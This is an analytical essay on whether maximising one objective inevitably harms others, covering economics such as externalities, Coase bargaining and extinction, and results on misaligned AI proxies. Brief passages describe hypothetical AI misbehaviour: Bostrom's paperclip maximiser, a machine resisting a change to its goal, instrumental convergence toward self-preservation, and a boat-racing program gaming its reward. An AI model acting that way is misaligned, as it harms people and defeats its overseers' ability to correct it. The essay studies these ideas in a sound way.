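# Does maximising a single quantity inevitably harm others in the long run?

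## The claim and what its words mean

The claim that maximising a single quantity ends in harm to others recurs in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), business and government. The argument is that a system that tries to raise one number without limit, such as profit, clicks or factory output, gives no weight to anything the number leaves out. With enough time and ability, it will harm other people, and eventually that harm will exceed whatever good it does. Proponents have in mind companies that pursue returns for shareholders, state agencies that pursue quotas, and imagined machines that would pursue a goal with more than human skill. If the harm is inevitable, the only remedy is to have no such systems, but if it depends on conditions, people can look for those conditions and change them.

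### Two sources of the claim

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early version of the warning for machines. He worried mainly about speed, because a machine may finish its task long before its makers understand what it is doing, and their criticism then comes too late. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation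 of it".

Wiener's warning is narrower than the claim people now draw from it. He was writing about machines that their operators cannot efficiently stop or correct once started. The victim in his bottle factory example is the factory's owner, so the example does not by itself show harm to outsiders.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that its goal could be quite arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers made a bad enough mistake in designing its goals, the machine might turn first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would not need malice to do this, because the goal of maximising paperclips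 gives no weight to people.

Even a very clever machine would normally keep its goal of maximising paperclips, according to the usual argument, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) spelled out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose the machine considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It would judge the switch by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal will normally produce more of them, so the machine keeps it. Häggström allowed for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal.

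Bostrom used the same reasoning to reach a hopeful conclusion. In the paper that introduced the paperclip machine, he also proposed a maximiser that would do people a great deal of good, a superintelligence with a philanthropic top goal. He argued that such a machine would not deliberately give up its goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

Later versions of the claim are often stronger. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, which has long covered AI risk, extends the claim even to goals that stand in for human welfare, unless those goals include all human values. Its example is a machine that increases the number of smiles by rearranging human faces.

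### Optimisers and their objectives

An *optimiser* is a system (a program, firm, agency or person) that selects actions because they raise some quantity, and that quantity is its *objective*. This definition is deliberately broad. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) similarly calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which includes people, businesses, universities, governments and many AI systems. A robot may therefore be an agent while it runs and a lump of metal when somebody recycles it. This breadth lets people compare a firm with a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike.

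A *narrow* objective leaves out something that the affected people value. An objective is *unbounded* if more is always better. An objective can have one property without the other. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a narrow but bounded objective, whereas the total welfare of humanity (how well off people are, taken together) is unbounded but not narrow. Profit is both narrow and unbounded, and so is the number of paperclips.

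Many objectives are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what somebody wants. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for satisfaction. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2016 case in which designers rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The program steered the boat in circles, collecting points endlessly instead of winning the race.

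An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the price does not reflect. Smoke from a chimney is the standard example. Externalities can also be good. Korinek and Balwit mention a tool for scientific discovery whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns. They also do not require a system to have no externalities. A system that creates a lot of value while displacing some jobs may be worth having, provided somebody has counted the displaced jobs.

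"In the long run" is the vaguest phrase in the claim, because it can refer to the period over which an observer counts consequences or the period over which the optimiser plans. A firm that plans one quarter ahead can cause damage that lasts a century. Even an optimiser that looks far ahead may give the distant future little weight. Its *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which it reduces the weight of future gains and losses. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 in fifty years counts as a loss of less than 9 today. A longer period does not necessarily mean more harm, because while damage can accumulate, the people who suffer it also have time to notice it, complain, sue, legislate or take their custom elsewhere. Wiener was concerned with speed because the damage might be done before people could respond.

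### Whose goals the optimiser serves

Most optimisers act on behalf of a *principal*, a person or body whose interests can differ from everybody else's. Korinek and Balwit build their paper on this difference. In their terms, an AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody the system affects.

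They illustrate the difference with an example. Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises user engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. The type of failure depends on how Mark responds, since the software is the same either way. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it had a side effect he never wanted. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social.

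Wiener's bottle factory is a failure of direct alignment, since the owner goes bankrupt. A profitable factory whose smoke harms its neighbours is directly aligned but may still be socially misaligned. Better engineering can bring a system closer to its operator's wishes, but it doesn't protect outsiders when those wishes cause the harm. For that case, Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and markets. Bostrom saw the same danger to outsiders in a superintelligence that served only its creators.

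### What counts as net harm

Suppose a factory earns 10 in profit and sells goods worth 12 more to its buyers than they pay. Its smoke does either 5 or 15 worth of damage to the neighbours. Whether the factory does harm depends on whose gains and losses go into the sum.

| Who is counted | Smoke damage of 5 | Smoke damage of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | −5 | −15 |
| Buyers and neighbours | +7 | −3 |
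| Everybody, including the factory | +17 | +7 |

If harm means that somebody loses, the factory does harm in both cases, as does nearly every large undertaking. It does no harm in either case if harm means that the total falls, because its own profit helps to cover the damage. The claim about maximisers is most interesting under a definition between these two. *Net harm to others* means that everyone except the optimiser and its owner, taken together, loses more than they gain, compared with a stated baseline. By this measure, the factory benefits others with the lighter smoke and harms them with the heavier smoke.

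The sums rest on the assumption that a unit of money is worth the same to everybody. Korinek and Balwit describe an alternative, named after the philosopher John Rawls, of judging an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. If the neighbours are the poorest people in town, even the lighter smoke might fail that test.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the verdict. In the case with lighter smoke, suppose that the town was already in decline, so that buyers and neighbours together would have lost 9 over the period without the factory. With the factory, they end up 2 worse off than they started but 7 better off than they would have been without it. Now suppose that the owner could have paid 2 for a filter that would have cut the smoke damage from 5 to 1 without changing prices. Buyers and neighbours would then have gained 11 from the factory rather than 7, so the unfiltered factory leaves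 them 4 worse off than the best alternative.

If we measure harm against the starting state, we credit or blame the optimiser for everything else that happened in the meantime. If we measure it against the best alternative, almost everybody does harm, since few people or firms do the best possible thing for strangers. Measuring it against what would have happened without the optimiser is closest to what people ordinarily mean by harm, but that is hard to observe. Without a particular polluting firm, for example, a dirtier rival might have served the same buyers.

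### Why "one quantity" covers too much

Taken literally, the claim is about anything that maximises one quantity. A theorem in the theory of choice shows how little that phrase rules out. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They placed four conditions on its preferences:

- The agent can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
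- Its rankings do not run in circles.
- For any outcome that lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as attractive.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If all four hold, some function U assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, the agent acts as if it were maximising EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), where P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses gamble A.

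The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, such as keeping a secure job, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as attractive. If that gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome, the job has a utility of 0.8.

This procedure applies whatever the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the preferences need not be selfish, since a person may prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer to die rather than let their child die. The agent also need not be thinking about the number. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, if only one that ranks that exact history above every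 other. A generous person with consistent preferences therefore maximises one quantity in the theorem's sense, just as a selfish one does.

That is enough to refute the literal claim. Consider an optimiser whose objective is everyone's welfare. Economists call such an objective a *social welfare function*. It scores each option open to society, and the optimiser picks the option with the highest score. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. Since doing nothing is an option, this optimiser acts only when it expects people taken together to end up at least as well off as they would have been without it. But if the sum includes the owner's gains, the optimiser may still run the smokier factory, because the owner's gain of 10 outweighs the 3 that others lose. An optimiser that counts only the welfare of others would not make that trade. Its forecasts may be wrong,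 but the fact that it maximises is no reason to expect net harm to others.

Nobody has such an optimiser, and Korinek and Balwit explain part of the reason. A complete social welfare function needs a complete social ranking of the options, and the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining individual rankings has this difficulty, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking that covers only the choices on which nearly everybody agrees. They also warn that a bad welfare function will do social harm even when its designers mean well.

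The objectives people actually give to firms, agencies and programs are even narrower. The relevant question is what happens when an optimiser pursues an objective that leaves something out. Several mathematical theorems also address this question.

### Three strengths of the claim

Even when the claim is restricted to narrow objectives, different versions of it need quite different evidence. A single example of a harmful maximiser, however severe the harm, is consistent with all of them and so cannot establish which is correct.

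The strongest version of the claim is that every optimiser with a narrow, unbounded objective eventually does net harm to others. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a firm that pursued profit throughout its existence and left other people better off. The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute with a firm that still exists, because a defender can reply that the harm is still to come. Settling the question therefore requires a case that has ended, or a model simple enough that someone can work out its whole future.

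A more careful version holds that harm always follows under stated conditions. Wiener's warning is close to this, with the conditions that the machine's purpose is incomplete and its operators cannot intervene in time. To refute such a claim, a critic must find an error in the derivation or a case in which every condition holds and no net harm follows. Showing that the conditions never occur would leave the claim true but useless. The claim is also uninformative if its conditions already include the harm. For example, it is trivially true that an optimiser does net harm if its objective omits something valuable and it destroys more value there than it creates elsewhere.

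The weakest version is that maximisers of narrow objectives usually do net harm. Individual counterexamples don't refute this claim, which fails if most such maximisers in a fair sample leave others no worse off. Much of the philosophical writing on AI is closer to this version than its critics think. Bales and colleagues describe the arguments for catastrophe as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. One of those arguments rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. They state it for a "wide variety" of goals because it has exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

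A claim about what usually happens must also specify the population it covers. Bales and colleagues report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that applies well beyond AI: safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have, and designers, training methods and technical limits constrain those goals. A result about most conceivable objectives may therefore be a poor guide to the objectives in use. Even a high rate of harm among real maximisers would not show that maximising caused the harm. A workshop whose owner wants only a quiet life can also pollute a river, so the comparison must include optimisers with modest targets and organisations with no clear target.

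## Economic theory: when pursuing profit helps others and when it harms them

Profit is both a narrow and an unbounded objective, so if every such objective led to harm, a market full of profit-seeking firms ought to be a disaster. The best-known theorem about markets points the other way. The *first welfare theorem* describes an economy in which every firm maximises its profit and every household buys whatever suits it best at the going prices. Under certain conditions the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no rearrangement of production and consumption could make one person better off without making another worse off. The main conditions are:

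- Markets are complete. Everything people care about has a price, including goods for delivery in the future and insurance against every risk.
- There are no externalities.
- Nobody has market power, so no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Everybody has full information about what they are buying and selling.

To prove this, suppose that some rearrangement would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one, because they could then have bought it and had money left over for something more. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everybody's combined income. But that income comes from what people own and from firms' profits, and we assume that firms already maximise profit at these prices. No rearrangement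 of production could yield goods worth more than that income, so the supposed improvement is impossible.

An efficient economy can be very unjust. If one family owns all the land and everybody else works it for a bare living, the economy may still be efficient, because any gain for the workers would mean a loss for the family. The theorem also does not guarantee that nobody loses when a firm enters a market. A cheaper bakery may force an older one to close. However, buyers gain at least as much from the lower price of bread as rival bakers lose, so people other than the new baker gain on balance, if a unit of money counts equally for everybody. In theory, a firm can therefore maximise profit for ever without doing net harm to others. Real markets never meet all the conditions, so the important question is what happens when one of them fails.

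### When production does damage

Suppose buyers will pay P = 100 − Q for a good, where Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. The first unit is worth almost 100 to somebody, and the eightieth is worth 20. Competition drives the price down to 20, so firms sell 80 units and earn nothing beyond their costs. Buyers gain the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, which is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

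Now suppose each unit also harms neighbours who have no say in the matter. If the damage is 30 a unit, the neighbours lose 2,400, and people other than the firms are still 800 better off in total than they would be without the industry. If it is 50 a unit, the neighbours lose 4,000, and people other than the firms are 800 worse off. The break-even point is 40, the average gain to buyers from each unit. The firms have the same objective and make the same decisions in both cases. The size of the damage in real industries has to be measured.

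Even when the damage is 30, the industry makes too much, because each of the last thirty units is worth less to buyers than the 50 it costs the firms and neighbours together. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou traced this kind of waste to the difference between private and social returns. Industrialists generally consider only the private return, so self-interest directs resources well only where the two are the same. Factory smoke was one of his examples, and *Anatomy of Market Failure I* quotes his description of it as "a heavy uncharged loss on the community".

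The remedy, known as a Pigouvian tax, is a tax equal to the damage each unit causes. With a tax of 30, the price rises to 50 and output falls to 50 units. Buyers now gain only 1,250, but the tax raises 1,500, which equals the neighbours' losses, so the total rises from 800 to 1,250. If the damage is 50 a unit, a tax of 50 cuts output to 30 units and turns a loss of 800 into a gain of 450. The firms still maximise profit, but their costs now include the damage to the neighbours.

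This works only if the government knows how much damage each unit does. If it charges 60 per unit when the damage is 30, output falls to 20 units and the total returns to 800, the same as with no tax. A tax above 60 would be worse than no tax.

The tax can also reduce the total gain, including profit, when a market has a second flaw. A single seller facing the same buyers would make only 40 units and charge 60, since selling more would lower the price on every unit. With damage of 30 a unit, others lose 400 on balance, whereas they would gain 800 if firms competed. But the total is 1,200, higher than under untaxed competition, because lower output does less damage. A tax of 30 would cut output further, to 25 units, and reduce the total to about 938. People other than the seller would still benefit from the tax, because its revenue and the lower damage outweigh what buyers lose. Economists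 call this a problem of the *second best*, in which correcting one flaw while another remains can make the total smaller.

### Bargaining instead of taxing

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whoever caused it. He thought Pigou's followers had asked the wrong question when they asked how to restrain a factory from harming its neighbours, because restraining the factory harms its owner and customers.

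His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. Suppose the third steer would earn its owner $2. If the law makes him pay for damage, he won't keep it. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the cattle-raiser will accept anything above $2. The herd is the same size under either law, and only who pays whom changes.

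Sometimes the victim of a harm, rather than the person causing it, should change what they do. Coase supposed that a farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, for a profit of $2, and that cattle destroy $3 worth of it. A cattle-raiser who is liable would rather pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land fallow than pay $3 in damages each year, and both would gain. Charging the cattle-raiser for the damage without allowing such a deal would leave too few cattle and too much planting.

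These arguments became known as the *Coase theorem*, although economists disagree about what it states. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) counted dozens of versions, many inconsistent with each other. The version he defends holds that rational people who can bargain without cost will use resources efficiently, whoever has the rights at the start. That use will be the same regardless of who starts with the rights only if people's preferences and wealth meet further conditions. A poor family might refuse to sell a right to clean air for 1,000 but be unable to pay 1,000 to buy it.

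Efficient bargaining can still cause net harm to others. In the industry described earlier, each unit does 30 of damage. If neighbours have a right to compensation, the firms pay them 30 a unit and make 50 units, and others gain 1,250. If the firms instead have a right to make 80 units, the neighbours pay them 30 for each unit they give up. Output is again 50 and the total gain is again 1,250. But the firms collect 900 from the neighbours and 1,500 from the higher price, so everyone else, taken together, is 1,150 worse off than if the industry had never existed.

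| Damage of 30 a unit | Output | Buyers | Neighbours | Tax revenue | Firms | Everybody except firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 3,200 | −2,400 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Competition, tax of 30 | 50 | 1,250 | −1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Bargain, neighbours hold the right | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Bargain, firms hold the right | 50 | 1,250 | −2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | −1,150 | 1,250 |
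| Single seller, no tax | 40 | 800 | −1,200 | 0 | 1,600 | −400 | 1,200 |
| Single seller, tax of 30 | 25 | 313 | −750 | 750 | 625 | 313 | 938 |

Coase knew that costless bargaining was unrealistic, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the example, the best bargain raises the total by 450. If there are a thousand neighbours and each must spend more than 0.45 to reach an agreement, bargaining would cost more than it gains. Each neighbour also has a reason to let the others pay. Coase therefore thought that government regulation could well do better than bargaining when smoke affects many people. He added that regulation is also expensive and open to political pressure, so putting up with the harm is sometimes cheapest.

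Neither bargaining nor a tax protects every victim, because people not yet born cannot bargain or vote for a tax. Whether a profit-seeking firm harms them depends partly on how much weight it gives to the future.

### Patience and extinction

The economics of hunting provides a test of a common version of the claim, that maximisers become more dangerous the further ahead they look. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) shows that a single owner who maximises the discounted sum of all future earnings may choose to exterminate a species. The usual explanation of overhunting, that nobody owns the animals and so a hunter who spares one leaves it for somebody else, does not apply to this owner.

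In the simplest case, hunting costs nothing, the price of an animal is fixed, and the population grows along a *logistic* curve. If x is the number of animals, r the growth rate of a small population and K the largest population that the habitat can support, the yearly growth is r × x × (1 − x/K). Growth is slow when there are few animals to breed and when the habitat is crowded.

The owner can leave one more animal alive or sell it and invest the money. Leaving it adds r × (1 − 2x/K) animals a year to the growth of the population. Selling it earns the owner's discount rate, d. The owner goes on killing until the two are equal, which happens when the population is

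x = (K/2) × (1 − d/r).

Suppose a species grows at 5% a year in a habitat with room for 100,000 animals, each worth 1. An owner with a discount rate of 2% keeps 30,000. Killing the other 70,000 brings in 70,000, and the remaining herd supports a catch of 1,050 a year for ever, which at 2% is worth another 52,500. The total is 122,500, compared with 100,000 from killing every animal, so the owner preserves the herd. At a discount rate of 5% or more, no herd is worth keeping, because the money from the last animal grows at least as fast in the bank as the animal's descendants do in the wild. Slow-breeding species are the most at risk, and Clark's argument became well known through the blue whale.

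In this model, owners who discount the future less keep more whales alive. But even an owner with a discount rate of zero would keep the population at only half of carrying capacity, because the yearly catch is largest at that size. People who value living whales for their own sake may therefore lose a good deal even under the most patient owner.

Expected prices and hunting costs also matter. If the owner expects the price of an animal to rise by 3% a year, a discount rate of 5% has the same effect as one of 2% with a fixed price. Rising costs can save a species, since the last few animals are usually the hardest to find. According to *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979), extinction depends on whether the smallest population that is profitable to hunt is larger than the smallest that can sustain itself. A species that can recover from 1,000 animals survives if hunters give up when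 fewer than 5,000 remain, but hunters may push it past recovery if those figures are reversed.

The starting population can matter as much as the discount rate. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, considered owners whose benefit is not proportional to the catch. They found that a discount rate above the growth rate makes extinction the best choice only if the initial stock is small. Cropper later showed, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, that if a species needs some minimum number to survive and the stock is small enough, extermination is the most profitable choice at any discount rate. For example, a herd already below the minimum will die out anyway, so its owner has nothing to gain by waiting, even if they value distant profits as much as immediate ones.

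### Patience between people who meet again

Patience can also protect people who are able to retaliate. The standard model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both cheat, each receives 1. If only one cheats, the cheat receives 5 and the other receives 0. In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two maximisers end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

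If the players expect to meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat in every later round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.5 or more. Two players who care only about their own payoffs can therefore treat each other well if they care enough about the future.

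A yearly discount rate of 5% gives a δ of about 0.95, well above the threshold. But δ must also reflect the chance that the relationship will continue. If that chance is only 50% each year, δ falls to about 0.48 and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even very patient players may not cooperate, because if each expects the other to cheat every time, cheating is the best reply.

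The victim also has to notice the cheating and be able to punish it. A supplier who receives bad cheques can stop delivering. A village downstream may not know which factory poisoned its water, and future generations have no way to punish anybody.

Cooperation between two firms can also harm everybody else. Suppose only two firms serve the market in the earlier example. If they agree to charge 60, they share the single seller's profit of 1,600 and earn 800 each per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the other can take nearly all of the 1,600 once, after which competition drives profits to zero. Keeping the agreement is worth 800/(1 − δ) to each firm, so it pays whenever δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. With damage of 30 a unit, others end up 800 better off if the firms are impatient and compete, but 400 worse off if the firms are patient and collude.

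### What firms ought to maximise

Taxes, bargains and the threat of retaliation do not change the firm's objective. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that it should not be changed. He wrote that a corporate executive is an employee of the firm's owners and should serve their wishes, which usually means making as much money as possible. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the firm's interests require is spending other people's money. He compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, which nobody elected the executive to do. He also doubted that skill in running a company qualifies anybody to fight inflation or poverty.

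Friedman held that executives should pursue profit only while obeying the law and "ethical custom" and competing openly, without deception or fraud. His position therefore depends on how good those rules are. In the example with damage of 50 a unit, firms that follow his advice leave others 450 better off under a tax of 50, but 800 worse off without the tax.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People who buy electric cars or free-range chicken to reduce harm to others presumably want their companies to reduce harm too. Friedman would answer that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separable, as with gifts to charity, but often they are not.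 If a shop sells high-capacity gun magazines, its shareholders may be unable to undo the harm by giving the profits to a gun-control campaign, whereas the shop could have prevented it by not selling them.

They illustrate this with a company that can earn $150 while doing $60 of damage, or $100 while doing none. The clean option is better for society by $10. A shareholder who counts each dollar of damage to others as a loss of λ dollars to himself will vote for the clean option if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, which means λ is above 5/6.

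Even if most shareholders would vote that way, a takeover can defeat them. Suppose the market expects the company to stay clean and values it at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that, if he wins, he will buy out anyone who refused at a lower price. Each small shareholder knows that his decision will hardly affect the result, so he sells. The bidder switches to the dirty option, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30. Nobody has the same incentive to reverse the change, since a buyer would pay $150 for a company worth only $100 when clean. Hart and Zingales call this tendency *amoral drift*. They acknowledge that American court rulings and takeover defences have weakened it, but think it persists because many directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise market value.

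Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on the main lines of company policy. This answers part of Friedman's complaint, because executives would no longer choose good causes on their own authority. But it gives outsiders only limited protection. In the numerical example, shareholders who count damage to strangers at half its cost would still vote for the dirty option. Hart and Zingales also concede that maximising market value might be the best workable rule if shareholders disagree enough about social questions. They think Friedman is right if harm can be separated from profit, or if laws make firms bear the full cost of the damage they do, but they find neither condition very plausible.

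### Work that nobody measures

Once owners have chosen an objective, they must get their employees to pursue it, usually by rewarding something measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. They began with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to neglect to foster curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills, which the tests don't cover. Public bodies that set targets face the same difficulty.

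In their model, a worker divides effort between the two tasks, and an hour spent on one makes an hour on the other more tiresome. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose that B₁ is 10 and s is one half. If B₂ is 15, the best bonus is 2.5, far below the full value of the measured work. If B₂ is 25, the formula gives −2.5, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. If the tasks help each other, s is negative and a larger bonus makes sense.

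Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds it exactly as tiring as the measured one. For example, a builder might happily work eight hours for a fixed wage on a job whose value is the hours spent on careful work multiplied by the hours spent on finishing quickly. If the builder spends four hours on each, the value is 16. A bonus for speed might persuade the builder to work ten hours, but all ten would go into speed and the value would be zero.

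This helps explain why so many employees receive little or no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite American fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees ran nearly identical restaurants and kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. They had much stronger incentives to sell, but they owned the business and would bear the loss if they ran it down.

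Besides weakening the bonus, employers can give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another, so that a reward for the first set does not draw effort away from the second. They can also forbid distractions, such as private business during working hours. The fixed wage works only because the model assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. A worker who disliked every hour of work and cared only about pay would do nothing for a fixed wage, and would neglect the unmeasured task under a bonus.

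## Mathematical results on objectives that leave something out

AI researchers often assume that a program that maximises a score will neglect whatever the score leaves out, much as a worker who cares only about a bonus neglects whatever the bonus doesn't cover. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such a program when it has the power to rearrange the world and never stops. They proved that it can do unlimited damage, but only under conditions that only some situations meet.

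### A robot with an incomplete objective

In the model, a person (the principal) cares about L attributes of the world, such as income, health and quiet. More of each is always better, and a function U gives the principal's welfare for any combination of them. The principal can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, because nobody can write down everything they care about.

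A resource constraint determines which combinations of attribute levels are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of the resource. Each attribute also has a minimum level. Within these limits, the robot gradually raises the proxy as high as possible.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resource to increase one in the proxy, so the world would not have settled. This outcome need not be bad for the principal. For example, if the proxy includes income but omits quiet, and quiet can fall only slightly, the extra income may be worth more to the principal than the lost quiet.

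Under Theorem 2, the robot eventually pushes welfare down to any given level, however terrible, or below it, if the world meets a condition called compactness and the minimum possible value of at least one omitted attribute is low enough for that level. This happens whichever attributes the principal put in the proxy and whichever route the robot takes.

Compactness means, roughly, that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. It rules out trades that stay worthwhile however far they are taken. Suppose welfare is 2a + b and the constraint is that a + b can be at most 0. Giving up a unit of b always allows one more unit of a, which is worth twice as much. A robot that maximises a then makes the principal better off without limit, even as b keeps falling. Compactness tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or takes more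 resources to produce, which is true of many things people want.

The result requires that welfare can fall below a given level before the omitted attribute reaches its minimum. How low the minimum must be depends on that level, so a robot may do only limited damage if the minimum is fixed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends posts or videos. To its designer, total welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. If it starts from a random or chronological feed, with plenty of diversity and well-being, total welfare rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happened for every pair of attributes they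 tried as the proxy.

The loss in this example is limited. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are at 5. Maximising the proxy would therefore worsen a feed that started with a total of 19 but improve one that started with 10.

### A case with two attributes

A smaller example shows the role of the floor more clearly. Suppose the principal values only a and b, with U = a + b, and a resource limit means e^a + e^b can be at most 2. The robot maximises a and ignores b. The world starts at the limit, with a = −1 and b = 0.49, so a can rise only if b falls.

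| a (in the objective) | b (left out) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

The principal gains at first. At the start, a little of the resource adds more than four times as much to a as it takes from b. Welfare peaks when a and b are both 0, where the two rates are equal. But a can still rise to almost 0.69, so the robot continues, even though each further bit of the resource adds less to a and takes more from b.

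If b has a floor of −10, welfare ends near −9.3. If the floor is −0.1, the robot has to stop when a is about 0.09, and welfare ends near −0.01, which is better than at the start. With a floor of −1, welfare returns to exactly its starting level, and with any higher floor, maximising a never leaves the principal worse off. The robot has the same objective, the same abilities and unlimited time in each case.

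In practice, many things can limit how far something left out of an objective declines. Working conditions can get only so bad when employees can easily find another job, or when a law requires safety at work. Damage to a lake that nobody owns may have no limit short of killing everything in it.

### From the principal to other people

These theorems concern the principal's welfare, so they describe what Korinek and Balwit call a failure of direct alignment. They do not by themselves show that anyone else is harmed.

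To apply these results to third parties, we must let U stand for the welfare of outsiders, which requires several further assumptions. Outsiders' interests must combine into a single measure, a problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave for future work. The optimiser must also use up something that outsiders need. A firm that takes water from a river does this, but a firm that invents a cheaper way to clean water may relax the constraint for everybody. Finally, we must assume that the things outsiders value can fall to a low level, and that nobody stops the optimiser before they do.

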